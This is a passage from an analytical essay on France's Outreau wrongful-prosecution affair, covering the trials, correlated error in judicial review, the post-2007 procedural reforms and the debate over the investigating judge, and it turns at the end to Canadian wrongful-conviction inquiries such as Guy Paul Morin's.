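Several layers of review seem to offer this sort of protection. But suppose all three reviewers read the same file, and each misses an error only when nothing in the file reveals it. They will then miss the same 300 cases, so the second and third checks add nothing and 30% of the errors get through. This is called correlated error, and the second signatures on the psychologists' reports also produced it.

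Outreau probably fell somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that the file hides 20% of the errors from everybody. If each checker still misses 30% overall, each must miss one in eight of the remaining errors, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If those remaining failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20%.

A fourth reader of the same file would lower this by only about a seventh of a percentage point. If an outside inquiry revealed half of the hidden errors, the three original readers would let through only about 10%. This invented example illustrates why a new source of evidence can help more than another reader.

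The calculation is generous to the Outreau magistrates in assuming that each of them works as hard as someone checking alone. A judge who knows that others have approved a decision, and that a court will examine it later, may look less closely. If deference raises everyone's failure rate, three checks can miss more errors than a single careful one.

Guy Canivet, another witness before the inquiry, said this spreads responsibility. The prosecutor recommends detention, the investigating judge requests it, the custody judge orders it and the chamber reviews it, so nobody has really made the decision. He called it "de la bureaucratie judiciaire" (judicial bureaucracy).

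### The magistrates' defence

The magistrates' main defence was that they had too little time and too much work, which is hard to dispute for the first detention hearings. A custody judge who receives a large file late in the evening cannot test the theory behind it. It is also unfair to blame Marlière for not questioning a detainee whom the law barred him from meeting.

Being busy is a weaker excuse for the extensions, because everyone knew months ahead when each period of detention would end. A ministry circular recommended giving the custody judge at least two weeks' notice, yet the judges at Boulogne approved every extension. The excuse is weaker still for the decision to hold a trial. The investigating chamber heard the arguments on 4 June 2003 and ruled on 1 July. By then it had seen the case many times, and it could order any further investigation it wanted. Being busy also does not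 explain why judges treated a denial as a reason for detention.

Some of the magistrates thought they had done their job. Aude Lefebvre, a member of the chamber, said that the institution had worked well and that the panel had never treated its earlier decisions as final. Gilles Straehli, who presided over the investigating chamber in Nancy, said judges like him had never understood that parliament expected them to contradict investigating judges systematically. He had a point, since opposing every decision would be no more useful than approving them all. But a reviewer seldom hears a good reason to disagree if nobody in the system has the job of arguing for release.

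Beauvais similarly complained that the prosecution had never recommended release. According to the inquiry's report, however, the chief prosecutor's office supported releasing Alain Marécaux when his health was failing. Jean-Amédée Lathoud, who ran that office, admitted to the inquiry that "nous nous sommes trompés faute d'esprit critique" (we were wrong for lack of critical thinking). After an internal inspection, the justice minister referred only Burgaud and Lesigne to the magistrates' disciplinary council, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

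Reviewing judges outside France also defer to investigators, including those who are not judges. Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage, a law professor in Paris, told the inquiry that reviewing judges in other European countries approve nearly everything that police and prosecutors request, including in the adversarial systems of Italy and the United Kingdom. These judges mostly check whether a request is lawful rather than whether it is wise, and they trust colleagues who know the case better.

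## The two Outreau trials

The assize court at Saint-Omer began hearing the case against seventeen defendants on 4 May 2004, with three professional judges and nine jurors. The jurors had not read the investigating judge's file and had to decide based on what they heard in the courtroom. The accusers told their stories again there, and lawyers for every side, including seventeen for the defence, could question them.

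The prosecutor was still Gérald Lesigne, who had written the final submissions against the defendants. His superior, Jean-Amédée Lathoud, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that this was normal, and that a prosecutor who writes the charges should answer for them in court. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the arrangement meant that Lesigne could ask for acquittals only by contradicting his own submissions. Yves Jannier, who prosecuted at the appeal, thought that anyone who had followed an investigation should not take part in the trial.

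### Badaoui's retraction

Florence Aubenas, who covered the trial for the newspaper *Libération*, told the inquiry that about half of the reporters arrived believing in the network. Many of the accused believed in it too. Each thought he or she was the only innocent person there, and they avoided touching one another so as not to look like a gang. The reporters began to doubt as the defendants stood up one after another and denied everything in tears.

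Thierry Delay, who had always denied the crimes, then admitted them and said there had been four abusers, "quatre et seulement quatre" (four and only four). The defence lawyers took turns asking whether their clients had been there, and he said no each time.

The children began giving evidence on Monday 17 May. The public had to leave the courtroom, but reporters could watch most of the evidence on a screen in another room. On Tuesday evening, while the court was discussing inconsistencies in the children's evidence, Badaoui interrupted. "I lied about everything," she said, in Lichfield's translation (*Child abuse trial's collapse pitches French justice system into crisis*, 2004). She called herself a sick woman and a liar, and told the defendants one by one that they had done nothing. Aurélie Grenon then withdrew her accusations too.

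*Le Monde* wrote on 7 May about the trial of the Outreau paedophile network, but its front page of 20 May was about the broken lives of 13 innocent people.

On 24 May Badaoui accused them all again. "My children did not lie. I was there and I saw it all," she said, according to BBC News' *Ten convicted in France sex case* (2004). Before the trial ended she admitted for a second time that she had made it up. Paul Bensussan, a psychiatrist who worked with the defence, remembers a subtler answer. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, du Dr Paul Bensussan* (2026), he recounted that when the presiding judge asked whether she was saying her children had lied, she replied that they had not lied but were sometimes mistaken.

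Eight of the thirteen people she had cleared were in custody when the trial opened. Crime Library, a true-crime website, mentions only one release after the retractions. Others may have been released later in the trial, but judging by their total time in custody, Thierry Dausque and Franck Lavier seem to have been held until about the verdict.

### Questioning the children

The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the children's accusations looked fragile only once both sides could question them in a room where adults did not automatically confirm what they said. Éric Dupond-Moretti, who defended Roselyne Godard, gave an example in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Éric Dupond-Moretti* (2026). Godard sold bread and sweets from a van, and the Delay boys had said that she had five children. Another woman who sold bread from a van did have five children, who went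 to school with the boys, and anyone could have checked this in 2001. Dupond-Moretti also said that a boy who had described watching his father murder a little girl retracted this in court.

However, children were still exposed to suggestion in the courtroom. On 2 June someone asked one of the older boys to look around the room and say who had hurt him. He named the four people who had confessed, and stopped. Stéphane Durand-Souffland, a reporter for *Le Figaro*, was watching the boy's face on the screen. He told the inquiry that he saw a child-protection association's lawyer, who was beside the boy, mouth the name "Lavier" and indicate Sandrine Lavier. The boy then added "the lady in blue, Mrs Lavier". The people watching the screen were in uproar, but in the courtroom the presiding judge carried on. Dupond-Moretti described the same incident. The court convicted Sandrine Lavier a month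 later.

The questioning was also hard on the children. A social services manager told the inquiry that some had to come to court in Saint-Omer or Paris five days running and wait in a windowless room. Éric Maurel, then a prosecutor at Saint-Omer, told justice ministry inspectors that defence lawyers had harassed the children, and mentioned a child aged about ten who had been questioned for several hours. Dupond-Moretti denies terrorising a small girl. He points out that a hundred people were there each day, including most of France's court reporters, and that none of them wrote that he had.

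The defence had to test these accusations, and by May 2004 it could do so only by questioning children in front of strangers about events at least four years old.

### Seven acquittals and ten convictions

The court gave its verdict on 2 July. It had deliberated for 17 hours according to Lichfield's *Minister apologises after child sex trial ends in farce* (2004), or 15 according to the agency report in China Daily's *Ten convicted in French pedophilia case* (2004). It acquitted Roselyne and Christian Godard, David Brunet, Karine Duchochois, Pierre Martel, Odile Marécaux and the elder Daniel Legrand. It convicted the four people who had confessed and six who had not:

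| Convicted at Saint-Omer | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Thierry Delay | 20 years |
| Myriam Badaoui | 15 years |
| David Delplanque | 6 years |
| Aurélie Grenon | 4 years |
| Dominique Wiel (acquitted on appeal) | 7 years |
| Franck Lavier (acquitted on appeal) | 6 years |
| Thierry Dausque (acquitted on appeal) | 4 years |
| Sandrine Lavier (acquitted on appeal) | 3 years |
| Daniel Legrand junior (acquitted on appeal) | 3 years |
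| Alain Marécaux (acquitted on appeal) | 18 months, suspended |

(Crime Library is the source for the sentences given to the last five defendants.) Wiel, whom all his adult accusers had cleared, received a longer sentence than two people who had admitted taking part.

Nobody outside the jury room knows why the court convicted the six. Assize courts did not give reasons in 2004, and the law keeps their deliberations secret. A conviction needed eight votes out of twelve, so up to four judges or jurors may have voted to acquit any one of the six.

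Lesigne had asked for some of the convictions, and Lichfield thought a confused and divided jury had obeyed him. That can't be the whole explanation, since the court gave Wiel more than the prosecution had requested. Wiel's lawyer said slander had tainted her client in the jurors' minds. Press pressure is a poor explanation, because newspapers and television had by then been calling all thirteen innocent for six weeks.

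The children's statements are a more likely reason for the convictions. Badaoui had changed her story to the jurors three times, each time in effect admitting that she had lied. Jurors who stopped believing her accusations had no particular reason to believe her retractions. They could reasonably disregard her testimony and consider the remaining evidence, which was mostly what the children had said. The court convicted Franck Lavier, for example, of raping his stepdaughter and abusing four other children.

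The mistake may have come in the setting aside. Take the invented neighbour again, with starting odds of 1 to 20 and a likelihood ratio of 5 for each accuser. A juror who thinks that three adults and three children have accused him independently gets odds of

1/20 × 5⁶ ≈ 781,

a probability of 99.9%. The adults then withdraw, and the juror crosses them out. Three children remain, and three independent accusers still give 86%. If two of them were only repeating the third, the right figure is 20%. The retractions were also evidence about the children. They showed that this investigation could produce several detailed, matching and false accounts of the same person, so they should have lowered the jurors' confidence in every other account it had produced.

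Dupond-Moretti called the verdict illogical, because there was no evidence against any of the thirteen. The justice minister, Dominique Perben, apologised that day to the seven the court had acquitted. He did not address the case of the other six, who appealed.

### The Paris appeal

The second trial, held on appeal, opened in Paris in November 2005 and lasted three weeks. Odile Mondineu-Hederer presided, with two other judges and twelve jurors. Over a three-year period, assize courts acquitted only 64 of the 1,262 people retried after a conviction (5%), according to the Ministère de la Justice.

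This time the court heard François-Xavier Masson, the police commissioner who had written more than three years earlier, in July 2002, that his officers had found no structured network. The jurors at Saint-Omer could not have read his conclusion themselves because they had no access to the file, so it mattered a great deal which witnesses each court chose to hear.

The defence also had a better idea of what to ask. One of the Laviers' children lived with a carer, who told the Paris court that the girl had never heard anything about the case on radio or television. Sandrine Lavier's lawyer, Philippe Lescène, knew that the carer's own reports contradicted this. The carer also admitted that the girl had seen a magazine on a table, with a photograph of her parents captioned "Les pédophiles d'Outreau". Police had recorded at the time that the girl told them three men had raped her, one of them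 "David", whose surname she thought was Legrand because she had heard that name on television.

Jannier, the new prosecutor, described to the inquiry a pattern in the order of such statements. The Lavier girl first spoke of violence at home and did not allege rape until February 2002, when the story of the murdered Belgian girl was being widely reported.

The experts did no better than the carer. Bensussan had criticised a report on a boy who described his father killing a five-year-old girl in a red dress and hiding her under the bed, wrapped in *balatum*, a kind of floor covering. There was no murder, yet the report found nothing to suggest that the boy invented facts. Bensussan thought the boy sincerely believed the story, but nobody had asked how a child with a small vocabulary knew the word *balatum*.

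On 18 November Badaoui said that the six had done nothing and that she had lied. Thierry Delay supported her, and two of the children admitted that they had also lied. The Saint-Omer court had recorded some of the children's evidence for the appeal court, but when the Paris court played one of the tapes, it found a German television film on it.

Jannier then asked the court to acquit all six, which French prosecutors rarely do. He called the case a "millefeuille d'errements" (a layer cake of errors), as quoted in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Houillon, 2005). The defence lawyers gave up their closing speeches and held a minute's silence for François Mourmand. On the eve of the verdict, Jannier's superior, Yves Bot, came to the courtroom to express his regrets to the six (Taipei Times, 2005). Some magistrates objected that he was apologising before the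 court had ruled. The court acquitted all six on 1 December.

### Challenge or luck

After four years of judicial investigation and review had failed to clear the innocent defendants, they may have been saved by luck rather than by open questioning from opposing lawyers. They could not prove that they had never been in the Delays' flat, and the case collapsed because one woman decided to tell the truth. If she had kept lying, all thirteen might have gone to prison.

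The accusers had been retracting for years before the Saint-Omer trial. Grenon and Delplanque had each cleared a suspect in early 2002, but returned to their earlier accounts when Burgaud questioned them. At Saint-Omer, a dozen lawyers in the room had good reason to encourage any accuser who wavered. Badaoui retracted the day after the children first gave evidence, during an argument about inconsistencies in that evidence. The timing does not prove that the argument caused her retraction, and guilt or exhaustion may have contributed as much. But a retraction was always fairly likely in this case, and the accused had previously lacked a setting in which an accuser could retract and not be questioned back into the old account.

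Luck better explains what happened afterwards. The lawyers had exposed the weakness of the evidence, but the court still convicted six of the thirteen. Opposing lawyers can show a jury that a case is weak, but they cannot make it acquit. To be cleared, the six then needed the new right of appeal and a different prosecutor.

The Paris trial was not much of a contest either, because the prosecution and the defence ended up asking for the same verdict. It is better evidence for giving a case to somebody new than for making two sides fight over it. (Psychologists have compared adversarial and judge-led procedures in the laboratory, where they can run the same case more than once.)

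### Rennes, 2015

The younger Daniel Legrand stood trial a third time. The accusations covered years before and after he turned eighteen, and the Paris acquittal dealt only with what he had allegedly done as an adult. A juvenile assize court in Rennes did not try him for the earlier period until 2015, when he was in his thirties.

Several of the victims, by then adults, accused him directly. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the prosecutor spoke of false and reconstructed memories. The prosecutor asked for an acquittal, which the court granted. Some of the Delay sons still believe they were abused by people the courts cleared. The sons were victims of terrible crimes and may be sincere, but the acquittals of all thirteen are final.

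At Rennes, the court acquitted Legrand even though his accusers stood by what they had said. This is some evidence that a defendant in this case could be acquitted without an accuser admitting to lying. The evidence would be stronger if the prosecution had argued for a conviction and the jurors had not spent ten years hearing Outreau described as a judicial disaster.

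## What France changed after Outreau, and why the investigating judge survived

The Assemblée nationale opened its inquiry into the affair in December 2005. Its chair, André Vallini, was a Socialist, and its rapporteur, Houillon, came from the governing party. Its members held more than 200 hours of hearings, sent questionnaires to liaison magistrates in Germany, Italy and Canada, and made more than seventy proposals. Parliament enacted many of these in 2007, but the central proposal never took effect.

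### Three judges in place of one

The Assemblée nationale inquiry put much of the blame on the isolation of the investigating judge and the custody judge. It proposed abolishing both offices and giving their powers to panels of three magistrates, roughly one panel for every 500,000 inhabitants. A magistrate with at least seven years' experience would lead each panel, and one of the other two would come straight from magistrates' school. The members considered but rejected a minimum age for investigating judges. One of the two judges who had investigated the Angers abuse case, which people cited as a model, was almost as young as Burgaud.

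Each panel would sit on fixed days every week, which would have ended most of the late-night detention hearings. It would have to discuss the evidence itself, with a lawyer present, before detaining anyone. It would review each detention after three months, and the investigating chamber would do so after six, even if the detainee had not asked.

The Socialist members supported panels for investigations but wanted to keep a separate judge who ruled only on detention. They had the better argument, because three judges who had just found enough evidence to place someone under formal investigation would hardly hesitate to detain that person, as the justice minister Christiane Taubira later observed in *Projet de loi relatif à la collégialité de l'instruction* (2013). The custody judge was a weak check at Outreau, but the majority's plan would have removed that check altogether.

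A panel might still have helped Burgaud's suspects, because a colleague with doubts would have had a vote. But three judges who read the same file may make the same mistakes, and two junior members may defer to the third.

France had already tried a similar panel. Under the code of 1811, the investigating judge sat with two colleagues in a chamber that ruled on detention and on whether to close a case. According to Taubira's impact study, the colleagues took no interest in the investigations, and a law of 1856 abolished the chamber because it was useless and slowed everything down. A panel therefore helps only to the extent that its members each do their own work on the case.

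The inquiry thought its plan was affordable. It estimated that the panels and stronger investigating chambers would need 160 new magistrates, costing about €10.4 million a year, and pointed out that the State had just spent €12 million sending a decommissioned aircraft carrier, the Clemenceau, to India and back.

### The law of 5 March 2007

Parliament adopted the reform in February 2007. The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi tendant à renforcer l'équilibre de la procédure pénale* (2007), assigned every judicial investigation to a panel of three investigating judges from 2010. The panel had to decide together whether to place someone under formal investigation, ask for detention or send a case to trial, but one member could question witnesses alone. The law kept the custody judge, as the Socialists had wanted.

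The rapporteur of the Assemblée's law committee added the panels to the government's bill by amendment, and parliament accepted the government's more modest plan only as a temporary step towards them. That plan grouped investigating judges in centres (*pôles de l'instruction*), which took over all the most serious cases so that beginners would not handle them alone. But a centre needed only two investigating judges, and Boulogne would have met that minimum in 2001 with two who had come straight from magistrates' school.

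The centres also made it easier to assign a second judge to a case. Before 2007, a second judge could join an ongoing investigation only if the first agreed, so Burgaud could decline. The new law let the president of the investigating chamber overrule a refusal, as the president at Douai might well have done in 2002. The first judge stayed in charge and alone could request detention or close the case. But the second judge could decline to sign the closing order, and the parties could then appeal against it even where they normally had no right to.

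To address the grouped confrontations, a new Article 120-1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets a suspect accused by several people ask to face each of them separately. The judge cannot refuse merely because a group confrontation is taking place, but may refuse for other reasons. Even in a separate confrontation, an accuser who has read the file will still know what the others said.

In cases involving a *crime*, the law also requires the judge to film the questioning of anyone under formal investigation, including confrontations, and the police to film the questioning of suspects in custody. This would have covered Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque, because they were suspects as well as accusers. A recording would have shown whether Burgaud named Daniel Legrand before Badaoui did. Burgaud told the inquiry that recording would remove all ambiguity, although he thought it would be difficult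 in practice.

Nobody can watch a recording unless there is a dispute about what someone said. During the investigation, the judge who wrote the disputed record decides whether to allow the viewing. The law exempted organised crime and terrorism cases from recording until the Conseil constitutionnel struck down those exemptions in 2012. It also removed the need for consent to film child victims, because officers at Outreau had so often noted that a child refused. An exception remains for technical failure, which officers must explain in writing.

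Several measures concerned pretrial detention. A custody judge must now show, from precise facts in the file, that detention is the only way to achieve one of the permitted aims. Media coverage alone no longer counts as a disturbance of public order that justifies detention. A suspect must have a lawyer at the first detention hearing, which is normally public for adults. The custody judge can delay that hearing for up to four working days while the investigating judge checks facts that might allow release. The rule on lawyers would have helped Sandrine Lavier, and the rule on media coverage would have helped Franck Lavier.

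Parliament weakened the inquiry's proposal for automatic review. After three months of detention, the president of the investigating chamber may ask the chamber to examine the whole case, but does not have to, and nobody can appeal if the president declines. If the chamber does take the case, it can release people who have not asked for release, order new inquiries or replace the investigating judge. The inquiry had modelled its proposal on Germany, where an appeal court automatically examines any detention that reaches six months. About 80% of German pre-trial detentions in 2003 ended before six months. The review may partly explain this, but German investigations were also much shorter, so many of these people would have left custody early anyway.

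Parliament also rejected a two-year limit on pretrial detention. That limit would have freed several of the Outreau defendants before the trial at Saint-Omer.

The law gave the parties a say in the choice of experts. The judge must send them the order appointing an expert, and they have ten days to propose other questions or ask for a second expert from the official lists. Under this rule, Odile Marécaux's lawyer could have asked the psychologists to examine how the children's accusations had begun. But the judge can refuse, and the only appeal is to the president of the investigating chamber, who decides alone. The inquiry had proposed giving suspects a right to a second opinion, but the law let the judge decide that too.

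The judge must now also set out the evidence for and against each suspect in the closing order and respond to the parties' arguments. This makes it harder to copy the prosecutor's text wholesale, as Lacombe did, though a judge can summarise an argument without taking it seriously.

Christiane Besnier (2008), in *Présentation : Le phénomène Outreau*, thought that the law moved French procedure towards spoken and public argument but came up against a strong inquisitorial tradition. The details support her, since almost every measure gave the defence a right to make requests that the investigating judge or another magistrate could still refuse.

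### How the panels disappeared

The panels were due to start work on 1 January 2010. Parliament postponed them to 2011, then to 2014 and finally to 2017. The governments of 2009 and 2010 said that they did not have enough judges, and that it made no sense to recruit hundreds more when they were planning to abolish the investigating judge.

By 2013 the abolition plan had been abandoned, but there was still no money for the panels. Taubira's impact study estimated that they would require more than 300 new investigating judges, far more than the inquiry's figure of 110. The inquiry had planned to save posts by abolishing the custody judge and to spread the panels more thinly. The law kept the custody judge and required a panel for every case, however simple. A man arrested for killing his wife would have had to appear before three investigating judges and then a custody judge, even if he had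 confessed. Few investigating judges' offices were large enough for such a hearing.

Distance was another problem. Seventy-two courts had no investigation centre and would have lost all their investigating judges, leaving about 25 departments without any. The centres had already taken serious cases away from local courts. The deputy Jean-Luc Warsmann pointed out in *Question écrite n° 36301* that all those from the Ardennes had gone to Reims.

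Taubira proposed a more limited version. A panel would meet only if the judge, the prosecutor or a party asked for it, and only for certain decisions, such as a request for a new expert or the order sending a case to trial. This was a sensible use of scarce judges, because the defence could have demanded a panel on the points that mattered most. But the investigating judge would have presided over it. Parliament never passed the bill.

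In May 2016, *Amendement n° 392* (Raimbourg, Le Bouillonnec and Clément, 2016) proposed repealing the panels. The three deputies argued that the option of assigning a second judge and the new rules on closing an investigation were already enough to prevent another Outreau. A group of left-wing deputies tried to save the panels in July with *Amendement n° 133* (Dolez, Asensi and colleagues, 2016), but the Assemblée rejected it. The repeal passed in the *Loi de modernisation de la justice du XXIe siècle* (2016) on 18 November, six weeks before the panels were due to start. Parliament had also voted for panels in 1985, 1987 and 1993, for investigations or for detention alone, and had repealed each of those laws before a panel sat.

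The deputies had little evidence that the other safeguards were enough. The justice ministry collected figures on the new centres from March 2008 but stopped in November 2010, partly because the government had announced it would abolish judicial investigations. The incomplete figures show that 55 centres received 1,486 serious cases from smaller courts, and only 146 of those cases (10%) had more than one judge. Chief prosecutors said that working in pairs helped to train new judges and was useful in difficult confrontations, but warned that the second judge's role was sometimes only nominal. Suspects and victims rarely asked for a second judge.

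### Disciplining magistrates

Burgaud received an official reprimand in April 2009. According to INA's *Justice Burgaud is not sanctioned by the Superior Judicial Council*, a summary of a television report, his lawyer called the decision political, while Karine Duchochois, Dominique Wiel and Alain Marécaux could not understand why there was no real punishment.

It is hard to design a rule that would have punished the investigating judge more severely without threatening every judge who makes a bad decision. Grouped confrontations were legal, and the investigating chamber had approved his refusals. The inquiry wanted the disciplinary council to punish magistrates who disregarded the guiding principles of procedure. Parliament tried to write a similar rule into law in 2007, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck it down because it could have led the disciplinary council to judge court decisions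 before any appeal had settled them.

A version that passed in 2010 covers only serious and deliberate breaches of an essential procedural guarantee, and only after a court has confirmed the breach in a final decision. This protects judicial independence, but it excludes almost everything that happened at Outreau, because tunnel vision is not deliberate.

In 2026 France had the same argument about a case in which investigators had apparently failed to pursue an accusation for months, whereas those at Outreau had pursued accusations far beyond the evidence. An eleven-year-old girl, Lyhanna, died in the Gers, in the south-west. The man suspected of killing her had been accused in August 2025 of raping another girl, but nobody had questioned him about it, according to RTL's *Affaire Lyhanna : Gérald Darmanin saisit le CSM contre la magistrate d'Auch* (2026).

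Bruno Retailleau, leader of the conservative Républicains, complained that magistrates were hardly ever punished. franceinfo's *Combien de magistrats ont été sanctionnés ces 15 dernières années ?* (2026) found that the council had punished 70 judges in fifteen years and recommended about thirty penalties for prosecutors. France already had about 7,900 magistrates in 2005, so the two together come to fewer than one in a thousand a year. That rate does not show whether the council is too lenient, because nobody knows how many magistrates deserved a penalty.

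Magistrates and investigators replied that they lacked staff and that the ministry kept changing its priorities, from drug trafficking to the killing of women by their partners to child abuse. They told franceinfo's *Une priorité en chasse une autre* (2026) that they could not treat every case as urgent. Atlantico's *Affaire Lyhanna : cette mentalité de citadelle assiégée* (2026), an opinion piece, took the official inspection as proof of systemic failings and of a bureaucracy in which nobody is held accountable. On 12 November the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, referred a magistrate in Auch to the disciplinary council over her handling of the earlier case, a step that accuses her of fault but does not establish it.

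The threat of punishment probably works better against neglect than against tunnel vision, because a magistrate usually knows that a file is sitting unread. But the threat doesn't give the magistrate time to read it. It could also distort decisions if the penalties follow the most recent scandal. A magistrate who fears another Lyhanna case more than another Outreau will find it safer to detain people on weak evidence.

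### The case for abolition

The best-known proposal for abolishing the investigating judge came from Delmas-Marty's commission in 1990. Under it, prosecutors would run every investigation. A judge who took no part in gathering evidence would protect suspects' liberty and supervise the inquiry, and an appeal panel could take the case away from the prosecutor. The defence and the victims would gain new powers.

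The inquiry's members disagreed across party lines about abolishing the investigating judge, and Houillon argued against it. He answered the claim that nobody can be both investigator and judge by pointing out that investigating judges had already lost much of their judicial role, above all the power to detain. But the case for abolition is strong on this point, because investigating judges still ruled on the defence's requests and decided whether to send a case to trial. When Burgaud refused separate confrontations, he was judging a challenge to his own methods.

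It is much weaker on who should investigate instead. At Outreau, abolition would have put the prosecutor, Lesigne, in charge, and he believed in the network too. Houillon also cited a case from Worms in Germany, where prosecutors lead all investigations and a separate judge rules on detention. German courts acquitted 25 people of raping 16 children there, after some had spent nearly two years in custody. The Worms case shows that a disaster very like Outreau can happen without an investigating judge, though one case can't show which system makes more mistakes.

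Gilbert Thiel, an investigating judge, gave the inquiry an example that supported keeping the role. Relatives of a baggage handler at Roissy airport had falsely accused him of being a terrorist. Thiel thought the case might have ended differently if the man's lawyer had needed to find the proof of his innocence. Italy's experience with reform was also discouraging. The country replaced its investigating judges in 1989, and fifteen years later many Italians complained that constant amendments had left the new system incoherent.

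President Nicolas Sarkozy nevertheless announced in January 2009 that he wanted to replace the investigating judge with a judge who would supervise inquiries but no longer lead them. In September a committee chaired by Philippe Léger, a former advocate general at the European Court of Justice, recommended much the same. Most of its members also wanted the justice minister to keep authority over prosecutors. In March 2010 the government published a draft code under which prosecutors would lead every investigation, under the control of a "judge of inquiry and liberties".

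This combination was the plan's greatest weakness. A minister who can influence prosecutors' careers would have had authority over the people investigating corruption in the minister's own government. An investigating judge can have tunnel vision, but the judge's next promotion doesn't depend on a suspect's political ally. Houillon had warned in 2006 that abolition would require fully independent prosecutors, which he did not want either, because he thought an elected government should set a common policy for the whole country.

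In March 2010, the European Court of Human Rights made the problem harder to ignore with its ruling in *Medvedyev and Others v. France*. The French navy had held a cargo ship's crew at sea for thirteen days on suspicion of drug trafficking. The court restated that the official who reviews an arrest must be independent of the government and of the parties. It accepted the delay because the ship was far from France and because investigating judges saw the men soon after they landed.

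In *Moulin v. France* (November 2010), a lawyer from Toulouse spent about five days in custody before an investigating judge examined her case. A deputy prosecutor had seen her earlier, but the court ruled that this did not count, because French prosecutors were not independent of the government and might later act against her at trial.

The two judgments concerned only who may review a detention, although they are sometimes treated as a defence of the investigating judge. Both the Léger committee and the draft code gave that task to a judge, so France could have abolished the investigating judge and still complied. The rulings did make it harder to give prosecutors more power without changing their status, and the government never put the draft code to parliament.

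Tunnel vision and political interference need different remedies. Independence protects an investigator from the minister, but it doesn't make the investigator doubt a favourite theory. France could have left investigations with an independent judge and asked a different judge to rule on the defence's requests. Taubira's optional panels came close to this, but the investigating judge presided over them.

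Since 2013 the minister can no longer give prosecutors instructions in individual cases, but the minister still proposes their appointments and disciplines them, so the main objection to the 2010 draft has been only partly resolved. In 2026 the government pursued a different reform, a guilty plea for the gravest crimes. Darmanin withdrew it on 10 June after a committee of the Assemblée rejected his bill, according to Martinique La 1ère's *Justice criminelle : Gérald Darmanin annonce retirer son projet de « plaider-coupable »*. Christophe Bayle, who leads the association of local bar presidents, called this a victory for the rule of law and said the plan had given victims no chance to speak, in franceinfo's *Retrait du "plaider-coupable" criminel du projet de réforme de la justice* (2026). Outreau is another reason for caution, because Badaoui and Grenon had both confessed, and only a full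 trial showed that their accusations against others were false.

The investigating judge survived partly because the two main reforms interfered with each other. The plan to abolish the office gave the government a reason not to pay for panels, and when that plan failed, no replacement for the single judge was ready. But the office now handles fewer cases. New cases sent to investigating judges fell 42%, from 28,063 in 2007 to 16,230 in 2012, and the number was about the same in 2024. Prosecutors already lead the investigation for most French suspects, without the independent status that Houillon thought abolition would require.

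## Canadian inquiries into wrongful convictions

Canada has no investigating judge. The police investigate, a Crown attorney (the public prosecutor) presents the case, and a defence lawyer challenges it before a judge and often a jury. If opposing parties were enough to prevent tunnel vision, Canada should have little of it. Wolson and London (2004), who were lawyers for one of the country's public inquiries, write that officials long took pride in the near infallibility of the adversarial system. DNA tests later cleared people it had convicted.

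### Guy Paul Morin

Nine-year-old Christine Jessop disappeared on 3 October 1984 from her home in Queensville, a small town north of Toronto. Walkers found her body 56 kilometres away on New Year's Eve. In February 1985 her mother and brother told two detectives that their neighbour, Guy Paul Morin, was a "weird-type guy" who played the clarinet. Five days later, before either detective had interviewed him, one of them referred to him in notes as "suspect Morin".

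Fred Kaufman, a former appeal judge, later led the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin, which heard 120 witnesses and summarized its findings in its *Executive Summary* (1998). Kaufman thought that detectives were entitled to follow a hunch, but that these two had fixed on Morin without realizing how firmly. When they interviewed him, they found it suspicious that he said the body was "across the Ravenshoe Road", because they did not know the area well enough to realize that every local knew the road.

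Morin's time card showed that he had left work at 3.32 p.m. The drive took 42 minutes, so he could not have been home before 4.14. Christine's mother and brother had told police that they got home from the dentist at 4.10 and that she was already gone. If they were right, Morin could not have taken her. But the dentist and his receptionist said the Jessops had left at 4.20. The drive took 14 minutes, so they would have got home at 4.34, twenty minutes after the earliest time Morin could have arrived.

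Kaufman accepted that the detectives may have been right about the time. But they went beyond recording the conflict. Over two and a half hours, they told the Jessops that their times were wrong and suggested that the kitchen clock was slow, which the detectives did not believe. They kept no detailed notes. Christine's mother, Janet, later testified that the family had thrown the clock out because it was faulty, although a later television re-enactment showed it still hanging in the kitchen. Her revised time removed the best evidence that Morin was innocent.

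The forensic evidence was also weak. A hair stuck to Christine's necklace looked like Morin's under a microscope, and a scientist at Ontario's Centre of Forensic Sciences let the detectives think this was important. Two of Christine's classmates turned out to have similar hair. The scientist and a colleague also matched several fibres from Morin's car and home with fibres from where the body lay. They had examined many thousands of fibres, so a few could easily have looked alike by chance. They also knew before the first trial that fibres had been contaminated in their laboratory, but they did not tell the police, the lawyers or the court.

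Police used the hair and fibres to justify the arrest and the searches, prosecutors used them to keep Morin in custody, and two appeal courts cited them when considering whether to overturn his acquittal. As at Outreau, these decisions seemed to confirm one another but depended on the same weak evidence.

Robert May, a prisoner, said Morin had confessed to him in jail, and another prisoner, known publicly as Mr X, said he had overheard the confession from the next cell. Both badly wanted to get out. Experts diagnosed May as a pathological liar, and Mr X heard voices. Both had passed lie-detector tests, which gave the prosecutors some reason to believe them, but the prosecutors played down the psychiatric records when they should have reconsidered.

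Leo McGuigan, the lead prosecutor at the second trial, told the inquiry that he now accepted Morin's innocence but still believed May. By then May had withdrawn his story, reinstated it and accused McGuigan of conspiring to frame Morin. Kaufman called McGuigan's continued belief in May tunnel vision "in the most staggering proportions".

The adversarial system produced the correct verdict at Morin's first trial, in 1986, when the jury acquitted him. But Canadian prosecutors can appeal an acquittal, and Ontario's Court of Appeal ordered a second trial, at which another jury convicted him. He was acquitted again in January 1995, after DNA tests showed that semen on Christine's underwear was not his.

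The case against Morin had grown between the trials. One constable now said that his dog had detected Christine's scent at Morin's car. Another remembered Morin staring straight ahead when the constable called at the house on the night she vanished. Janet Jessop said that she had recognised Morin's voice in a scream on the night of the funeral. No record from the time supported any of this. Kaufman found that many prosecution witnesses' memories had improved as the case went on, partly because they had absorbed what other people told them. This fits Findley and Scott's argument that the adversarial contest can worsen bias. After the acquittal, which could have made it doubt its theory, the prosecution looked for more evidence of guilt.

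### Thomas Sophonow

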